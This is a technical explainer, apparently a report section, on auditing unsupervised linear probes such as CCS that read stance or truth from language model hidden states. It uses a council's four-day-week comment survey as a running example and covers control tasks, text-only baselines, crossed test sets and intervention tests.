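COPA is more vulnerable to this problem than the council's template. COPA's answer choices change with every question, so their tone varies from pair to pair and subtracting the means cannot remove it. The council's template always uses the answer words "for" and "against", so subtracting the means removes any constant difference in tone between them. However, the tone of the comment can still make one word fit better than the other.

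### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also reported failures of CCS in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Farquhar and colleagues describe the paper as finding that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. Schouten and Bloem add that this happened in various experimental settings, possibly because the heads were learning another feature.

A competing feature can go unnoticed when the training data contains no negated statements. Schouten and Bloem report separate directions for whether a statement is true and whether it names the right country. The two always agree in affirmative statements, so training on those alone cannot separate them, and a head may use both.

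Suppose truth and the right country each contribute +1 or −1, and the head weights truth by 1 and the country by 1.5.

| Statement | Truth | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | 2.5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |

The head is right on every affirmative statement and wrong on every negated one. This matches the reversed ranking of negated statements that Vicidomini found on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

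Residents use negation too. "I'm not against a four-day week" mentions opposition without expressing it. If most comments state a position without "not", a head could rely partly on which position a comment names and still look accurate, but fail on comments that name a position to reject it.

### Politics when the prompt asks about facts

In the experiments with Alice, the competing feature came from text the researchers had added. Canavan and colleagues looked for the same problem in datasets where two features were already present. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained as an assistant, and tested both prompting methods and heads.

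Their LIAR dataset consists of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. One template contained the claim that the statement was politically left-wing, and the other contained the claim that it was factually correct. Each template followed the claim with a question about whether it was true or false.

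When the prompt asked about politics, every method agreed better with the political labels than with the factual ones. Every method except the ensembles of PCA heads still did so when the prompt asked about facts, so the first result alone does not show that the prompt determined which labels a method matched better.

The success on the political question therefore does not show that the methods follow the prompt. A head that always reads politics also passes that test:

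| Prompt asks about | Head that follows the prompt | Head that always reads politics |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Politics | Politics |
| Facts | Facts | Politics |

Only the factual prompt separates the two heads. A researcher measuring political leaning with only the political prompt would have reported that the method was accurate and well-behaved.

Canavan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites with labels for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other features. When the prompt asked about toxicity, the methods did well. When it asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting still matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

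They conclude that political leaning and toxicity are more salient in the model than factual correctness and sexual explicitness. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same results it is meant to explain. A model with 8 billion parameters may also lack the knowledge needed to classify many of the politicians' claims in LIAR as true or false, which would leave a weak factual signal whatever the method. The PCA ensembles recovered some of that signal, so missing knowledge cannot be the full explanation.

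LIAR is the closest of these experiments to the council's task of reading stance. If heads trained without labels can easily find political leaning, they may also easily find support for a four-day week. However, the head might detect whether a resident sounds left-wing instead of whether the resident supports the plan. It would then misclassify a conservative shop owner who likes the plan because her own staff work four days, or a trade unionist who opposes it because contract cleaners would get nothing. Most of its other readings would still look right.

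### Changes to maths solutions

Canavan and colleagues also added features to GSM8K to compare weak distractions with strong ones. Each prompt contained a correct solution and an incorrect one, and the model had to judge the claim that the first was more correct than the second. They made a randomly chosen solution stand out in one of three ways.

| Change | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
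| A professor agrees with one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

A simple match between an opinion word and an answer word could explain the film-review result, but not this one, because the professor's sentence said he had given a particular number as the answer, while the prompt was completed with "True" or "False". A head could still detect that the professor's number also appears in one of the solutions.

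A drop of 10 points is milder than the result on the film reviews, where heads lost sentiment altogether, but it is still substantial if the original accuracy is modest. A head that starts at 70% can lose only 20 points before its accuracy is no better than chance. The small effects of punctuation and tense suggest that, for the council, exclamation marks are less of a worry than a comment that cites a doctor, an economist or a union.

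### Ensembles and easy labels

If the intended concept is only the second or third strongest feature, combining many heads might recover it. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from 128 or 256 heads, using either random directions or the leading components of difference PCA. In the version without labels, they added the heads one at a time. They gave each head a weight of +1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise, so that heads with opposite signs did not cancel out.

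Such a vote can repeat a bias that most of the heads share. Suppose the endings of each comment sit at ±1 along a stance axis and ±2 along a tone axis, with stance and tone unrelated. A random direction in this plane separates the endings by tone whenever its angle to the stance axis is more than 26.6°, which is true of about 70% of directions. Most of the heads would therefore track tone, and so would their consensus, usually.

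Another approach adds labels from a much easier task. Canavan and colleagues used statements about which of two numbers is larger. They trained one head only on these labels and another on the sum of the CCS loss and the loss on the easy labels. They also tried weighting the members of an ensemble by their performance on the easy task. A head with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number statements got about 55 times the weight of a head with 0.5 ($e^{0.4/0.1}$).

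Number comparisons have no political leaning, so a head that detects only political leaning should do no better than chance on them and get little weight. However, the direction for true arithmetic may differ from the direction for true claims about tax policy. On LIAR, with a prompt about facts, neither the head trained on easy labels nor the one trained with the combined loss matched the facts better than it matched political leaning.

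The PCA ensembles helped, but no technique worked reliably across all the datasets. To keep heads along large features from dominating the sum, every member's scores were made to vary equally, but this reduced accuracy in the test with the professor. Normalising within clusters did not appreciably improve results in that test either, although it had worked with random words in earlier studies.

For the council, the equivalent of number comparisons would be a set of plain comments about another workplace policy, such as free parking, with known stances and a mixture of tones. This set might keep the head from tracking tone, but it would also need to include supporters and opponents from both left and right to keep the head from tracking general political leaning.

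### Why the heads of 2022 looked robust

Burns and colleagues' results are more favourable to CCS. For each model, the table gives the standard deviation across templates, in percentage points, and the accuracy without and with the misleading prefix of wrongly answered questions.

| Model | Spread, prompting | Spread, CCS | Prompting without → with prefix | CCS without → with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
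| RoBERTa | 6.2 | 4.1 | 64.3% → 65.6% | 62.1% → 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 3.8 | 76.3% → 75.5% | 78.5% → 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 2.5 | 56.0% → 59.2% | 61.7% → 61.2% |
| T5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 58.8% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 7.1 | 2.7 | 80.4% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 83.8% |
| T0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 90.5% → 88.2% | 77.6% → 75.0% |

CCS had the smaller spread on every model except T0. This does not contradict the TruthfulQA result, because the two experiments measured different things. Burns and colleagues trained each head on all of a dataset's templates together, then compared its accuracy across them. Farquhar and colleagues trained a separate head for each template. A head trained on nine templates can work equally well on all of them even if training on a tenth would have produced a different head.

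Accuracy can also stay the same across prompt templates while the readings of individual comments change. Two templates that are each 80% accurate may disagree on as many as 40% of comments if their errors fall on different comments.

The prefix clearly lowered prompting accuracy only on UnifiedQA. It included the claims that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that telescopes work using beams from the eye. Burns and colleagues hoped that the model would imitate these errors while still representing the right answers internally. But the model behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual text.

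On film reviews, "positive" and "negative" were no longer UnifiedQA's most probable next tokens, and numbers like those in the prefix often replaced them. The researchers take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. Its behavior looks more like confusion about what kind of answer to give than a deliberate choice of the wrong sentiment.

Even a prefix that worked as intended would be a weak test for competing features. The same text came before every question, so it could not by itself split the questions into two groups, the way Alice's changing opinion did. Choosing whichever sign scores better weakens the test further, because a head that tracked a speaker who was always wrong would score as well as one that tracked the truth.

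The experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice avoids this problem because she is wrong only about companies, so the other topics determine the sign. In it, almost half of the CCS heads on Chinchilla tracked Alice's opinion.

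## Controls for telling a stance direction from an artefact

A head that reads tone, or the opinion of someone quoted in the comment, can still have a low held-out loss, agree across random seeds and have a large eigenvalue gap. To detect such a head, the council needs comparisons in which it would behave differently from a stance head. The easiest comparisons take only computing time, while the most demanding need people to write or label texts.

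### Random heads, shuffled pairs and untrained models

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested randomly initialised CCS heads before any training. They averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Using test labels to choose the better sign raised the accuracy, but cannot by itself explain this result.

A simple model shows how random directions can do so well. Suppose the intended concept shifts the difference between a text's two endings by a vector of length $r$, while everything else in the difference has a typical length of 1 and spreads over many directions. A random direction picks up a little of both, and its expected accuracy with the better sign is about

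$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

This gives 56% for $r = 0.2$, 75% for $r = 1$ and 90% for $r = 3$, so random heads reach 75% when the concept shifts the hidden states about as much as everything else combined.

Burns replied that a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random heads would do so well on most models and datasets. He was probably right, since Roger had kept only datasets on which heads trained with labels did well, and Fry and colleagues' random heads did worse on a broader mix. Either way, 50% is the wrong baseline. The council should score perhaps 1,000 random heads on its labelled comments, setting their signs the same way as the trained head's, and count how many do as well as the trained head. If few do, the result can't be explained by almost any direction working.

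Shuffling the pairs tests whether the head has learned from the contrast between endings. The council matches each "for" text with the "against" text of another, randomly chosen comment. These endings need not contradict each other, because one resident can support the plan while another opposes it. A head trained on shuffled pairs should therefore have a much higher held-out loss than one trained on real pairs. If the two losses are similar, the original head has probably fitted chance patterns. A head that tracks tone instead of stance also passes this test, because shuffling disrupts tone as much as stance.

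The third comparison uses an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes sentiment classifiers trained with labels on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. How much better the classifier performs on BERT than on the copies measures what BERT's training contributed. A comparison with random guessing would also count what the classifier can learn from the input words alone.

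*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched newer models for hidden-state dimensions that respond to groups of related words. Untrained copies of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models. When the search used no labels, it found nothing in the Qwen and Gemma copies and one incoherent group of words in the Mistral copy. If the council's method gives similar readings on an untrained copy, the head is responding to the words themselves and not to anything the trained model derives from them.

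### Control tasks and selectivity

The practice of also testing a head on a deliberately meaningless version of its task, called a control task, comes largely from Hewitt and Liang, who assigned tags to words at random. A head's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was 26.0 points for their linear head and 4.5 for their head with one hidden layer. Cutting that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the head's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

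Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear heads on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may simply make it easier to recognise individual words and memorise their tags.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same random tag everywhere, so the best solution is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. The language model itself may contribute to the memorising, so accuracy on random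 tags doesn't measure the head alone.

Random labels can also be a weak control. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a flexible head to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers, and it reached 88% where a linear head reached 32%. An identical head trained on random labels did no better than chance at predicting the real answers. The paper takes this as evidence that the first head was reading out information rather than solving the questions itself. But a head that could solve the questions would also have failed after training on random labels.

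A more useful variant shuffles labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to heads that predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a head could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling labels among states at the same position keeps the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. Heads trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their results.

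### What the words alone give away

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the text but not the hidden states. The usual one counts how often each word appears in a text, gives rare words more weight, and fits a linear classifier to the weighted counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), whose heads detect unsafe prompts, also tests baselines that use pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The character sequences did best. Length is worth including for the council too, since opponents may write longer comments.

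Such baselines can be strong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), heads sorted exam-style questions into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for word counts, 62% for sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise a text) and 17% for guessing. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that heads did better overall than text-only classifiers at identifying steps of reasoning, but slightly worse on one kind of step with formulaic wording.

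*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested heads on requests with misleading wording. The heads were trained with labels to read three yes-or-no properties of a request to an assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation, and whether it changes anything in the world. One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is already in the request. The table gives the share of requests for which the heads got all three properties right. Guessing would get 12.5%.

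| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Asking the model | 54.4–69.5% | not reported |

On misleading requests, the heads' lead over the best baseline grew to 20–24 points, so they used information that the baselines missed. But their accuracy fell by 30–34 points, so they also relied on some of the same cues as the baselines. A head's score on ordinary texts is a poor guide to its accuracy on text written by a furious supporter.

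The comparison with asking the model is less even, because the heads learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the prompt contained four examples. The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The council should still include asking the model as a baseline for stance, where a good prompt may do well. If the model's replies match the audit labels as often as the head's predictions do, the head adds nothing for the council's purpose.

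*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires heads to beat word counts by at least 10 points on one of its datasets. The threshold is arbitrary. Two of the four models that Choo and colleagues tested would fail it on ordinary requests, where they led by 9.2 points, but they led by 20 and 24 points on misleading ones.

A word-count classifier normally needs labels, but the council can train one to predict the head's readings instead. If it reproduces nearly all of them, the words with the largest weights are worth checking. Large weights on "support" and "oppose" would be reassuring, while large weights on "cowards" and "kindly" would suggest that the readings reflect tone.

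### A concept learned from its false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used an image classifier, ResNet50, and heads trained with labels. They first trained a head to detect a concept such as "horse" from 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. Then they collected 50 pictures without a horse that this head had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second head to separate these from other pictures without a horse. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second head detected the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first head, even though none of its training pictures contained the concept.

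The two readout directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary head's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept, presumably including grass and fences.

That conclusion is plausible, but the method itself produces some of the similarity. The first head had accepted all the false positives and classified every picture in its own training set correctly, so its direction perfectly separated the two groups used to train the second head. The second head may therefore have partly copied the first. The 74% accuracy is still a warning that a direction can look good even when it was trained without any examples of the concept.

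As a simpler check, the council can read the comments that the head scores as strongly "for" and collect the ones that oppose the plan. If most of these false positives are polite requests to drop it, the head is probably measuring tone.

### Changing the question and crossing the texts

The next tests change the inputs to the trained head. The council should not retrain the head for these tests, because a new head might find a different direction. It should still normalise each template separately, as in training.

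| Change | What a stance head should do | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| A new template | Give the same readings | The wording of one question |
| "For" and "against" become "A" and "B", in varying order | Give the same readings | A repeated word, or an answer's position |
| The same comments, with a question about an unrelated policy | Agree with its old readings about as often as chance | Tone, or general agreeableness |
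| Comments about another policy | Stay accurate | Vocabulary specific to the four-day week |
| Stance crossed with tone, topic and quoted opinion | Be equally accurate in every combination | Whichever property was crossed |

The unrelated-question control is especially easy to run because it needs neither labels nor new comments. If switching the template's question from the four-day week to dog licences barely changes the readings, the head cannot be measuring stance towards the four-day week. The substitute policy must have no plausible link to the four-day week, because a model could reasonably infer that someone who wants a four-day week also wants, for example, free parking.

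A head trained without labels may fail because a small model struggles to connect the letter "A" with the option it stands for. In that case, a head trained with labels would fail too.

Crossing tone with stance takes more work because the two usually go together in ordinary comments. The table shows how a head that detects only tone performs on 1,000 such comments and on a crossed set with equal numbers of each combination.

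| Comment | Ordinary set | Crossed set | Tone head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly supporter | 450 | 250 | Right |
| Angry supporter | 50 | 250 | Wrong |
| Friendly opponent | 50 | 250 | Wrong |
| Angry opponent | 450 | 250 | Right |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **50%** | |

A stance head that was 90% accurate in every row would score 90% on both sets. Many real heads will fall in between, so the council should report the accuracy for each row as well as the average. A head that scores 90% on the ordinary set and 70% on the crossed one is right on 95% of the comments where tone and stance agree but only 45% of those where they conflict.

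If nobody can write crossed texts, shuffling labels within groups gives some of the same information. The council marks each labelled comment as friendly or angry, then shuffles the stance labels within each group. The tone head still scores 90% on the shuffled labels, while the stance head falls to about 76%.

Topic and quoted opinion can be crossed in the same way. Two values each for stance, tone, topic and quoted opinion give 16 combinations, so ten comments for each makes 160. Half the comments should quote someone who disagrees with the resident, as the comment about the boss and email does.

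A crossed design covers only the properties people think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for these properties. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and writes each as a small program. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then looks at texts where a pattern is present but the label differs. Finally, it edits the pattern out and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

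The last step matters because a pattern can predict the label even if the classifier doesn't use it. Of ten patterns tested on a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. For sentiment, the method found no pattern that the classifiers used. Ravuru and Srivastava tested fully trained classifiers, not heads on frozen models, but the council could run the same programs against its head's readings.

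### Testing a statement against its negation

A study of the model's own stance can also compare each statement with its negation. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* does this for harmful and safe statements on 16 models. Each statement gets the endings "Yes" and "No", with probabilities $p_Y$ and $p_N$, and its opposite gets $q_Y$ and $q_N$. Two measures summarise the four numbers, polar consistency (PC) and the contradiction index (CI):

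$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_Y - q_N)^2 + (p_N - q_Y)^2\right] \cdot \text{sign}(p_Y - q_Y) \cdot \text{sign}(q_N - p_N)$$

$$\text{CI} = p_Y\, q_Y + p_N\, q_N$$

Accepting a statement should go with rejecting its opposite, so good values of both are close to zero.

| Head | $p_Y$ | $p_N$ | $q_Y$ | $q_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the statement only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
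| Accepts the opposite only | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The undecided head has a perfect PC, so the council would need both measures. According to the study, a negative PC marks a head that contradicts itself, but the head in the third row contradicts itself and has a positive PC. If each statement's two probabilities add up to one, both sign factors equal the sign of $p_Y - q_Y$, so PC cannot be negative.

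As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". On the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, whereas replacing negated opposites with rephrased ones changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The heads were therefore responding to negation and not just to an extra word. However, the analysis kept only cases with at least 62.5% accuracy, and selecting those cases requires labels. A head that tracks tone would also get excellent scores if every statement were friendlier than its opposite.

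### Models built to give two known answers

Mallen and Belrose test the method on models whose two competing answers they know in advance. They fine-tune eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gives 96 of these Alice-and-Bob models. In the sentiment dataset, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of about 2,000 positive words. If a head finds the right answer in Bob's prompts when Bob's answer is wrong, it can't simply be detecting what the model is about to reply.

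They measure success as the share of the gap between Bob's and Alice's answers that a head recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor comes from heads trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling comes from heads trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The table shows how much of the gap between them is recovered on hard questions in Bob's prompts.

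| Head | Sentiment | Average of all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, on contrast pairs | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| CCS, trained on easy questions with Alice | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Difference PCA, trained on easy questions with Alice | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Difference PCA, trained on all questions | 0.65 | 0.36 |

For sentiment, the floor is 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.99, so the two CCS figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.77. CCS did best when someone had already selected easy questions that the model answered truthfully, which weakens the advantage of not needing labels. The council's nearest equivalent would be to train on plainly worded comments first.

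Templates mattered even more. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 0.67 of the gap with a single template and −0.01 with a mixture of ten or more. When every template ended in the same question, it recovered 0.52. Varied wording can therefore be a poor choice for training a head, even though it is a good way to test one.

With these models, researchers can test whether a method distinguishes a right answer from a planted wrong one. But fine-tuning may have made the two answers unusually easy to separate, and none of the datasets is about stance. Building a similar model for the four-day week would take far more work than labelling a few hundred comments.

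### The audit

The council could run the checks in this order:

1. Write down the pass marks before looking at any results.
2. Compare the held-out loss with that of shuffled pairs, and the readings with those from an untrained copy.
3. Change the template and the answer words, then ask about an unrelated policy.
4. Test the head on comments that cross stance with tone, topic and quoted opinion.
5. Fix the head, layer, template, sign and threshold.
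6. Draw a random sample of real comments, have people label them, and score the head once, alongside random heads, word counts and the model's own replies.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows why it matters to fix the pass mark in advance and use the test set only once. The study looked for traces of paths that a language model had considered but not chosen. On a sealed test of 293 pairs, the head got both members right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice. This result counted as a failure under the criterion fixed in advance.

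Sion also warns against treating matched texts as independent. A head with random, independent outputs gets both members of a pair right 25% of the time, but one whose outputs always differ within a pair can get both right 50% of the time without any real information. When the council writes four versions of one comment for the crossed set, it should count them as one group in its statistics.

For a 95% interval of $\pm m$, the usual formula for the audit's sample size is $n = 1.96^2\, a(1-a)/m^2$, where $a$ is the accuracy. The cautious choice is $a = 0.5$, which gives the largest sample. Slightly fewer comments are enough because there are only 3,000 in total.

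| Margin of error | Large population | From 3,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 94 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 341 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 788 |

If 90% of residents support the plan, a sample of 341 contains only about 34 opponents, and the margin of error for accuracy on opponents can be as large as 17 points. A head that classifies every comment as "for" would score 90% overall. The council should report accuracy separately for each side, and could label extra comments that the head classifies as "against", weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Two people should label each comment, because labelling mistakes lower even a perfect head's score.

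After the audit, the council can still say that it trained the head without labels, but not that the whole process used none. If it uses the audit to choose between heads, it can't make the first claim either, because the labels helped determine which head it got. The audit would also tend to overstate the chosen head's accuracy. If 20 heads were each 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them on 100 labelled comments would score about 87%, and the council would need fresh labels to estimate its true accuracy.

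The council could also train an ordinary head on some of its 341 labels and test it on the rest. If that head does better, there is little reason to keep the one trained without labels.

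## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A head can pass every accuracy check without revealing how the model arrives at its replies. Suppose the model stores a resident's stance in two numbers of the hidden state, but its later layers use only one of them. A head that reads the other number would classify comments accurately, but changing that number would not alter the replies. The unpenalised birth-year head that Emneby and colleagues trained is one such case. Sion also cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) in which heads accurately read properties that the model did not need for its task.

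To test whether the model uses the direction, a researcher changes the hidden state while the model is processing a text, runs the later layers on the changed state, and compares the output with the original. The weights stay frozen. The council's contrast pairs stop at the answer word, so the council would have to add text for the model to complete. It could append "This answer is" to "The resident is for" and compare the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" with and without the change to the hidden state.

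### Adding, removing and exchanging

Let $v$ be the readout direction, scaled to length one. Adding pushes a state $h$ a chosen distance $\alpha$ along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Removing deletes whatever part of the state lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Exchanging gives text A the value that text B has along $v$, and leaves the rest of A's state alone:

$$h_A' = h_A + (v \cdot h_B - v \cdot h_A)\,v$$

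Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the first for stance and the second for tone, so that the stance direction is $v = (1, 0)$. Comment A, written by a friendly opponent, has the hidden state (−1, 2), and comment B, written by an angry supporter, has (1, −2).

| Change to comment A | New state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding with $\alpha = 2$ | (1, 2) | A friendly supporter |
| Removing | (0, 2) | Friendly, with no stance |
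| Exchanging with B | (1, 2) | A friendly supporter |

Adding works on any text, but the formula allows values such as $\alpha = 20$, which would produce a state unlike that of any real comment. Removing needs no choice of distance, but zero can be an unusual value. The council trained its head on states with the mean subtracted, whereas the running model uses the original states, so moving each state to the average value along $v$ is safer than moving it to zero. Exchanging uses a value that a real text produced, though interpreting the result requires two texts whose stances the council already knows.

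### Separating direction and translation direction

The example uses one direction both to read stance and to change it. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction $n$, which separates texts, from the direction $t$, which turns one member of a pair into the other. The two differ when another feature overlaps with the intended one.

Suppose stance still moves a state by ±1 along $t = (1, 0)$, but a friendly tone now adds (1.2, 1.6) and an angry tone subtracts the same vector. The direction $n = (0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to the effect of tone.

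| Comment | Hidden state | Score along $t$ | Score along $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly supporter | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Angry supporter | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Friendly opponent | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Angry opponent | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

Scores along $n$ classify every comment correctly, while scores along $t$ follow tone and get only half of them right. But $t$ is better for changing a comment's stance. Adding $2t$ turns the friendly opponent exactly into the friendly supporter. Adding $1.6n$ instead gives (1.48, 0.64), which has a supporter's score along $n$ but removes 60% of the comment's friendliness.

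The difference matters even more for removal. Removing the part along $t$ moves both the friendly supporter and the friendly opponent to (0, 1.6), which leaves no trace of stance. Removing the part along $n$ instead moves them to (1.56, 2.08) and (0.84, 1.12), which a later layer could still tell apart. Removing the direction a head uses can therefore fail to erase stance, even if the head reads stance with perfect accuracy.

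Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, make a similar argument against logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear head with labels, because it tilts the direction away from any overlapping feature, much as $n$ tilts away from tone. They prefer the difference between the two class means, which in the example is exactly $2t$. The two are equal only if tone is evenly split within each class. If 80% of supporters are friendly and 80% of opponents are angry, the mean difference becomes (3.44, 1.92), about 29° away from $t$, and adding it makes a comment friendlier as well as more supportive.

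### Sentiment, with and without labels

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared directions found with and without labels on the same task. They wrote short film reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was…"), filling the gaps with either positive or negative words, and took the hidden states at the adjectives. They found directions without labels using K-means and ordinary PCA, and with labels using the mean difference, logistic regression and a method that trains the direction on the outcomes of exchanges.

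They then exchanged values between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4B and counted how often the model's preferred answer flipped. One test used template reviews with new adjectives, and the other used 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews that the model had classified correctly. The table gives the best layer for each method.

| Direction | Labels | Flips, template reviews | Flips, real reviews |
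|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | No | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Mean difference | Yes | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Trained on exchanges | Yes | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random | – | 0% | 0.6% |

Directions found without labels did nearly as well as the two ordinary labelled ones. This is encouraging, but the reviews came from a template and differed in almost nothing except sentiment, so there was no competing feature for K-means or PCA to find. The council's comments differ in many ways, so the same methods could find a feature other than stance.

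The random row is also a weak control, because exchanging values along a random direction barely moves the state. If two hidden states of 2,048 numbers are 10 units apart, their values along a random direction typically differ by only about $10/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.2$ units. A fairer control would move the state as far along the random direction as the sentiment exchange moved it.

Tigges and colleagues also tested removing directions trained on exchanges, using the larger Pythia-2.8B. Removing them at every token and layer cut accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%. Removing a few random directions changed it by less than 1%. Adding increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction to an enthusiastic review made the continuations steadily more negative without wrecking the text. Tigges and colleagues were wary of pushing states beyond their usual range this way, but were somewhat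 reassured by how smooth the change was.

### Truth, and a comparison that includes CCS

Marks and Tegmark ran the most relevant test for this method, because one of their directions came from CCS. They trained heads on LLaMA-2 with statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, then intervened on statements about a different subject, Spanish vocabulary. Each prompt contained two worked examples, followed by a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and the words "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the hidden states around the end of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones.

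To measure the effect on false statements, they used the gap $g = P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, averaged over statements:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{g_{\text{false, after the push}} - g_{\text{false}}}{g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{false}}}$$

If the gap is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a push that raises the gap for false statements to 0.4 has an effect of $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. An effect of 1 means that the push raises it to 0.8, the normal value for true statements. For true statements, the effect is the decrease in the gap divided by the same 1.6.

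| Training statements | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
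| | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

CCS did about as well as logistic regression, so training without labels made little difference here. Both did worse than the mean difference on the 13B model, even though all three classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy. On the 70B model, most of the gap disappeared.

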